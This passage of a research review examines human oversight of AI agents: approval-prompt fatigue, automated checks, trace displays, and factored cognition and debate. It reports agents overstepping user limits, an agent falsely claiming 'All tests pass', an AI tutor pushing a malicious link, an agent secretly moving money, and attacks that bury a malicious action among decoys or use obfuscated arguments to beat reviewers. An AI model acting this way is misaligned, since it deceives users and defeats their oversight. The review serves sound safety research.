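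It is unclear why this group approved more often when asked. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action, so those who did see prompts may have been more willing to approve them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group's overall blocking rate includes everything "never" stopped and is still 20 percentage points lower than the rate among people asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported similar levels of control, so how much control they felt did not show how well they were protected.

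The sample is small, and only the first participants were randomly assigned to the three groups. Yan later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. Among the participants recruited before that change, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was larger (25 points), but only 16 of them had written rules. The difference between the group that wrote rules and the group with a model reviewer is less certain, and it wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

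An assistant can also overreach without doing harm. When people in the first group had to decide whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of 34 said yes. They may have welcomed the help. Hardly anyone wants a command that erases their files, but a user has the right to accept a lounge pass they didn't ask for.

Still, 59.6% is far above the 13.6% in the test with dangerous commands, although the participants were not programmers. They also refused only 5.9% of the necessary actions. They had several advantages over the testers. They saw just 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the prompts described each action in plain language.

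A third experiment fits this pattern. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. With an ordinary short prompt, people stopped 45% of the unsafe actions and 8% of the safe ones. The three experiments used different tasks, so the differences between their results don't measure the effect of repetition or rarity. But they are a reason to doubt any test of human approval that uses a dozen prompts and makes half of them dangerous, since real reviewers face hundreds of prompts, almost all of them safe.

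### Asking less often

Removing harmless prompts should reduce habituation, because people see fewer prompts. It should also reduce the rare-target effect, because a larger share of the remaining prompts are dangerous.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of prompts and then gets worse. If *C* is that number and *n* is the number of prompts so far, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

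*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half of them at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan applied these catch rates to 125 agent actions that a separate program had scored for risk. When the reviewer saw all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

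In this simulation, more oversight made the system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers get tired. About two-thirds of the simulated actions called for review, which is very different from ordinary use. Real reviewers also make mistakes even before they get tired. If a reviewer's catch rate is 17% at best and 5% when tired, asking less often can raise it to 17% at most.

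The simulation also shows how an attacker who can influence what an agent does could exploit a tired reviewer, by making the agent request many harmless actions and hiding a malicious one among them. With a policy that asked the reviewer to approve 88% of routine actions, 50 of these decoys gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a policy that asked the reviewer to approve 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 decoys.

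Fewer prompts also leave people more time for each one, which helps if the prompt contains something worth reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing people the user's original restriction and a history of the agent's steps raised the catch rate from 45% to 67.5%, but it also raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 39. At that pace, ten prompts a day would take less than seven minutes, but 200 would take more than two hours, which few people would spend.

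Agents can ask for permission less often in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents such as Devin that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Users seem more willing to refuse a plan than a single step, but a plan can't include a danger that only appears halfway through the work. An "always allow" button immediately reduces the number of prompts, but it also extends the agent's permission to cases the user hasn't thought about.

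A model could also predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained one on 205 people's decisions about which data an assistant could share. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident. Those decisions were considered answers to a survey about preferences. Predicting clicks on approval prompts would be easier but less useful, because a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time for Claude Code's users.

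### Planted test items

Another remedy is to mix in dangerous items on purpose. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners who miss too many must take more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such items also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, the students found more of the T's in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

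The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the test items. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the gain for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. Further experiments suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, not simply by giving feedback. In approval prompts, planted file deletions may therefore do little to help people notice a leaked password.

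Few other remedies for the rare-target effect have worked. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Planted items have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each scan.

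The software around an agent could test people by planting a dangerous command that it would never run, much as in the test with 1,053 testers. This would also give companies a catch rate from everyday work, which they otherwise lack. They would need many tests to learn much about one person. Someone who catches 3 of 20 planted commands has a measured rate of 15%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Results for a whole department would be more precise.

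Making danger seem more common would take even more tests. If 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a company would have to add about 106 fake dangerous ones to raise the share to 10%. That is one extra interruption for every nine or ten real prompts, in a system that already interrupts people too much. It makes more sense to remove most of the harmless prompts first and then add a few tests to the rest.

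### Automated review and the case for keeping people

An automated check can examine every action without getting bored. Auto mode's check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to win approval. Anthropic reports that, in tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. The 17% figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, but it is probably a better guide to everyday mistakes than the 11% of clearly dangerous commands that the check missed in the tester study.

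Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

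In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The best argument for keeping people in the decision is that they know what they meant, while the check has to infer it. This argument applies much more to questions of consent and preference than to spotting dangerous code.

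A natural compromise is to let the automated check handle most actions and ask a person only about those it flags. If 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the check catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the person sees about eight prompts instead of 1,000, and about half of them are for dangerous actions. Neither habituation nor the rarity of dangerous actions would then be much of a problem.

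But the person could then overrule the check even when it was right. In Yan's study, the model sent every case of overreach to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If people approved dangerous commands at that rate, an average of 2.6 of the 5 would run, compared with 0.55 if the check's decisions were final. People would probably be more careful with a command marked as dangerous than with a lounge pass. Even so, a company might reasonably let users overrule the check on a purchase but not on sending passwords to an outside server. Auto mode similarly requires users to switch modes or run the command themselves to send code or secrets outside.

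*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that flagged actions be reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approving the agent's output, and that people rotate between tasks to avoid fatigue. A large company could arrange this for changes to its main systems, but someone using an agent alone can't, because they both approve the actions and want the work finished.

Depending entirely on the check is also risky. If many users rely on the same check, it may make the same mistake for all of them, and attackers can practice against it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That is sensible, but reviewers need enough time and information to do better than the testers did.

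A refusal must also have an effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limit. If the software recorded each refusal as a rule against the outcome, not just against one command, the agent would have to ask before trying another way to reach that outcome.

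## What people catch when the agent shows its work

The testers who approved dangerous commands had to judge a single command in the middle of a session. They might have done better if they had reviewed everything the agent did, or its finished work. If so, the problem is the narrow request, and developers could fix it by showing people more. But if people still miss errors when they see all of that, the problem is that agents are hard to check at all. Several experiments from 2026 help distinguish these explanations, because their participants could see the agent's steps or its whole output and had minutes for each decision.

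### What a trace contains and what a summary leaves out

An agent's trace can include a log of every action, the agent's reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited. Most of this does not help someone check the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs of web-browsing agents by hand. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 mattered for verifying the answer. The rest included scrolling, dead ends and failed clicks.

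The trace often contains enough evidence to expose a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the agent's error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. So about 63% of the failures had unused evidence that a careful reader might have found.

Many users read only the short report that a coding agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the action logs of real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions. This figure is low partly because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so even an honest report with four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

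Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files but ran no tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common this is by having a language model check claims against the logs. The model's judgments agreed poorly with their own on 99 claims and were too lenient toward the agents, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the results.

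They also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, which compares the sequence of actions in the report with those in the plan and the log. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Reports may still drift toward the plan, but the correlation probably overstates how much.

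### The family trip to the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and lets the user take over the browser.

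In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Only one of the nine completed attempts to order a Hawaiian pizza went wrong. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed a log entry that recorded three items in the cart when there were only two.

Another task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

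Such an error is easy to miss, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's ticket costs $30, the younger child enters free and the family's passes cost $300. Four visits cost 4 × ($40 + $40 + $30) = $440, so the passes save $140. If the agent guesses $20 for the older child's ticket, it gets $400 for the visits and a saving of $100. Either way, it adds the prices, multiplies by four and subtracts the cost of the passes, so a reviewer who checks only the method and the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

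The next study showed that many people do review this way. Participants judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. The Flowchart showed the agent's actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation summary explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
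|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the sequence of steps, which is often sound, and can hide a step the agent carried out badly. A list of assumptions can make it explicit that the agent estimated the youth price.

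The ranking of the three summaries is tentative. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the Specification's may have been easier. People also spent longer with the Specification and went back to the full trace more often, partly because they had trouble fitting the separate requirements into the agent's overall process.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the linked display, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

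The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The whole improvement came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, though with so few people the difference could be chance. When they missed one, their confidence in their judgment averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The green check marks beside the requirements may explain the higher confidence. The researchers had prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. A reviewer could take that check mark as confirmation from a second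 source.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the pages that an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so users can interact with them. In one task, the agent had searched for cheap apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a user could correct the location on the page and see the right listings. Fourteen people did four tasks with HANSEL and four others with source links and an ordinary log.

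| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, ordinary trace | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 |
| Magentic-UI, with requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 |
| Source links and ordinary log | 17 of 28 (61%) | 3 of 28 |
| HANSEL | 19 of 28 (68%) | 1 of 28 |

Zhang and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the participant also supplied the right answer, so their catch rates aren't directly comparable with those for Magentic-UI. Participants who answered correctly took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, a statistically significant difference, but the gain in accuracy wasn't significant. On a five-point scale, participants rated HANSEL 4.0 for helping them identify problems and the ordinary display 2.6, though they caught only two more errors with HANSEL.

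Both experiments are too small to rule out a modest gain in the catch rate. Half of the answers in both were also wrong by design, which may have kept participants more alert than they would be with an agent that is usually right.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave the agent's complete output to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent. Each did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others, it had a silent defect that the required automatic checks didn't detect. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

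Participants readily identified the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One program had to add up each gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but this program would calculate $50. A test with a cancelled charge would still give the right result, so someone could find the defect only by trying a refund or noticing the mistake in the code.

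A test is informative only if faulty code would be less likely to pass it than correct code. In terms of odds,

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × P(pass if defective) / P(pass if correct).

Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being faulty and correct programs always pass the test. If faulty programs always pass too, a pass leaves the chance of a defect at 50%. If only 10% of faulty programs would pass a refund test, passing it lowers that chance to about 9%. The required checks in this experiment could not detect silent defects, and half of the programs that initially passed them were faulty. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

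Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often stopped before testing the requirement that the agent had got wrong.

| Where the 43 unsuccessful reviews ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the required check | 6 |
| Generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| A test of some other requirement | 5 |
| A result that exposed the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
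| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 |

Participants had the task description and all the code in all of these cases. In the 23 reviews that ended with generic checks, more information about the agent's work would probably have helped little, because those participants needed an idea of what might be wrong.

Skill seems to help people come up with that idea. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they dealt with the defect. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, because fixing a defect takes time.

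The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

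Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they saw which of their earlier solutions were wrong. They didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Practice may have contributed, but the improvement is a hopeful sign that people can learn to review agents. In ordinary work, reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

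### How developers review agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing things it must not delete, drafting plans with it and dividing the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small tasks finished quickly, and mostly reviewed the results afterward.

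To save time, the developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

The experiments give reasons to distrust these shortcuts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, so a plan is a poor record of what an agent did. Silent defects pass tests by definition, and people who knew less about the subject missed more of them.

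Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read. That is reasonable for a prototype, where some developers let the agent "run wild". Others were much stricter with code that had to fit into a larger system, and one approved every line because colleagues would expect an explanation. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 spoke in mid-2025 about fairly small tasks, so their habits may be a poor guide to reviewing agents that work alone for hours.

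In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Taking part in an agent's work may be more effective than reviewing it afterward. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people verified an agent's work better when they could inspect, question and redirect it at each step. This suits work that the user wants to think through anyway, but it is less attractive when they are using an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime.

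### Whether using agents makes people worse at overseeing them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes much of this weakness to how agents are designed. Agents produce plans, reasons and actions faster than a person can follow, and their developers mostly measure success by speed and completed tasks. Users respond by skimming and approving. They also get less practice at the work the agent does for them, so they gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as the machine becomes more capable.

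The essay also describes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents will learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports, which will weaken the next review further.

There is decent evidence that skill matters for oversight, including the gap between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. It is less certain that using agents erodes that skill, because the essay relies largely on studies of other kinds of automation and on users' own impressions. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months, some with agents and some without, and measure whether their catch rates diverged. The feedback loop is plausible, since training for approval made models more misleading in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the essay presents it as a risk, not as something observed in current agents.

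The essay argues that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem on their own, because people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. The Magentic-UI results support this, since a clearer display did not change the number of errors people caught. The essay therefore also recommends that employers have reviewers regularly do the work without AI and drop output targets that punish careful checking.

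### What more information repairs

More information helps most when a reviewer lacks a specific fact and would see why it matters. The supplier's changed bank details are one example, and the user's original restriction in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues is another. Better displays can also save time and may prevent needless refusals.

More information doesn't give people the expertise to judge an agent's work or to know what to test. It can still make them feel they have checked properly, especially when it is the agent's own plan, summary or list of completed requirements. Developers testing a new display should therefore plant errors and measure what share of them users catch, because users can become more confident and satisfied without catching more errors.

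Ordinary software can do some of the checking that people skip. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about a result if the log contains no action that could have verified it. This would expose "All tests pass" when no test had run, but not the refund error, because that program had passed real tests.

For such errors, Dissanayake and colleagues propose pointing out requirements that nobody has tested and helping users build suitable tests. The software could take each requirement from the original task description and ask the user for the expected result in a simple case, such as the total for a member who pays $50 and gets $50 back. Someone who can't read the code could answer the question, and the software could compare their answer with what the program returns. This question is also narrow, but it contains everything the person needs and doesn't reveal the agent's answer.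 The experiments haven't tested whether this would raise the catch rate, and it would miss any requirement the user forgot to write down.

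## Whether many small judgments add up to a sound decision

A question about one gym member's refund covers one requirement of a short program. Checking a week of an agent's work might take hundreds of such questions, too many for one person to answer carefully. But an agent could spread them among many people and combine the answers. If people judge the small questions well, the combined result could be better than what any one person would reach alone.

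Errors combine differently when every judgment must be right than when the majority decides. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all be right, and a different person judges each step with 95% accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judgments are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require 99.5% accuracy on each step.

In a vote, mistakes can cancel out. Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

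10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Voting can also make a chain of judgments more reliable. If five people judge each of the ten steps with 95% accuracy, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of steps, and the fifty quick answers produce ten correct majority verdicts about 99% of the time. This works only if people can judge each step without seeing the other steps and their mistakes are independent.

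### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe factored cognition as repeatedly splitting a complex mental task into easier, self-contained parts, which people can do without knowing anything about the larger task. Ordinary teamwork doesn't require parts to be this self-contained. Engineers who design a car's battery know they are helping to build a car, while someone working on a self-contained part of a physics problem needn't even know it is about physics.

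The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants to use such splitting to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method is called iterated amplification, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a repeating cycle:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of smaller questions that would help answer it.
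2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that combined answer directly, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part and produces the training examples. At first the main model's answers are useless, so the person answers whatever questions they can alone. Once the main model has learned those simple answers, the person can use them to build slightly harder ones. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each round in effect adds a layer to a tree of people passing small tasks to one another.

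If each question is split into three smaller ones, a tree with three layers below the original contains 40 questions. If all 40 answers had to be right, and each had a 95% chance of being right, the whole tree would be right only 13% of the time. A real tree may be more reliable, because the person who combines the answers may notice that some don't fit together.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A model trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. But they acknowledge that the experiment couldn't show whether people can split real problems, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

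The AI researcher William Saunders distinguishes two versions of the overseer's role. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a limited set. Christiano has guessed that a set of 100 million possible messages would probably be safe. That is how many two-word phrases a vocabulary of 10,000 words can form.

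Limiting how much each overseer sees protects against manipulation. A long text could contain a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts one overseer, whose answers could then corrupt others. If the set of possible messages is small enough, developers can check in advance that none of them would do this. However, people can no longer use skills that depend on seeing the whole, such as translating a sentence. An approval prompt shows the user about as little as a low-bandwidth overseer would see, but it lacks this protection because the agent can write anything in it.

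### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans tested factored cognition on people, with input from Ought, a research organization working on the idea. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require writing code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

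The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so the relay was probably slower than one person working alone. But 15 of the problems had five players or fewer, and therefore at most 50 minutes of work, so some of the failures may only reflect a lack of time. Goldhaber and Evans add that the players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice, and they draw no firm conclusion about factored cognition.

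The relays' failures are more informative than their success rate. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem. An error in a single line of their program remained when the last player finished. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and a large program, which nobody managed in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Writing that test didn't require understanding the whole problem, but looking for a bug usually did.

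### Judging an argument one step at a time

Each judge in Ought (2020) saw only one step of an argument, whereas relay players could read everything their predecessors had left. An expert read a whole movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

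Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step. For comparison, other judges saw only the main claim, or the main claim with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
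|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 65% |
| The argument in separate steps | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 69% |

When the judges assessed steps separately, their catch rate was 96%, but their false-alarm rate was 58%. Both rates are partly a result of the rule for combining their answers. Each step had about seven judges, and it failed if any of them gave it less than roughly a 23% chance. Any rule that lets one objection stop a whole plan increases false alarms. If judges wrongly reject 5% of good steps, for example, they will stop about 40% of sound ten-step plans.

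Ought chose the settings for this table after seeing the data, to keep accepted false claims rare. With two other settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%, not much better than the 51% from rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought calls the method brittle. The results don't establish that splitting an argument into subclaims works better than showing the quotes directly.

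Under one of the other settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and the second expert could only add short quotes. The judges could weigh the quotes sensibly and still be wrong, like the employee who sees a genuine invoice but not the changed bank details.

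Ought sees the experiment as early evidence that people who each see one step can tell some good arguments from bad ones. Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words to improve the results. The setup was already favorable in one respect, because Ought's employees wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited short arguments.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

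Ought's second expert had read the review and could look for the weak points. Debate, another proposal for supervising AI systems, relies on similar help. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack the weakest steps in each other's arguments, so a person only has to judge their final point of disagreement. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate (an "obfuscated argument").

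Their simplest illustration is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors. It does, and a standard test can prove this without finding them. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Someone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, which is extremely hard for a number this large. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

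A judge might learn to distrust that particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano could also build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, such as one about a ball on a string. They saw no reliable way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which were also long and complicated. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps each when less than half finished, and the largest disagreement over any final step was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

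Checking a random sample of steps works only if there are many errors to find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who never makes a mistake and checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If 50 steps are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 93%. Barnes and Christiano similarly concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search or would remain correct despite a few flaws. They had no remedy for other arguments, and thought the problem might limit both debate and iterated amplification.

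Writing out every step doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could check is far too long to produce.

Even an honest agent can present people with such an argument. It may ask them to approve hundreds of reasonable steps, one of which rests on a wrong assumption that the agent hasn't noticed. Testing the final result can sometimes make up for this, though much of an agent's work has no answer key to test against. The relay players had one in Project Euler's website, where they could check any answer, so a faulty program couldn't pass for a solution even though nobody had found the bug.

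### When a model splits the question

People wrote the arguments in Ought's experiment, but an agent that calls on people would normally divide the work itself. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 122 questions it was especially unsure about. The model split each question into about nine parts and answered them. It sent people the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and then combined all the answers.

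Splitting questions into parts raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on factual questions that required several separate lookups. It also seemed to help with questions about long stories, but the model sent people almost none of those parts, and the result (62.5%) was the same as the model's score alone. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people had to consider several constraints together. Across all 122 questions, individual answers were right about 26% of the time with splitting and 28% without.

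The worst results came from conversations and agent records in which people had to spot deception. Every answer reached by splitting the decision into smaller questions was wrong. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Nobody was asked whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. The sample contained only a few such cases, but the cause is clear enough, because even perfect answers to the questions about weeds couldn't have exposed the link.

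Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to correct this by having the model state the overall goal and explain why each part mattered. In a much larger test, with 416 people and 3,957 questions, the majority answers of groups of three were right 64.5% of the time when the questions were split into parts and 62.5% when they weren't. But splitting lowered accuracy on the cases that matter most for oversight. On questions that Google's Gemini got wrong when working alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36% to 22%. The groups also recognized 85% of unsafe plans for an agent's actions with splitting, compared with 90% without it.

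The likely reason is that people mostly reviewed answers the model had already filled in. On one set of questions, the model had answered 96% of the parts. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to the methods at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change, but people's tendency to accept suggested answers would produce the same pattern.

Even a well-chosen part of a decision can be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working toward its own goals). Experts may disagree about that no matter how small the question is. Splitting a decision still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

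### Why five judges can be worth fewer than two

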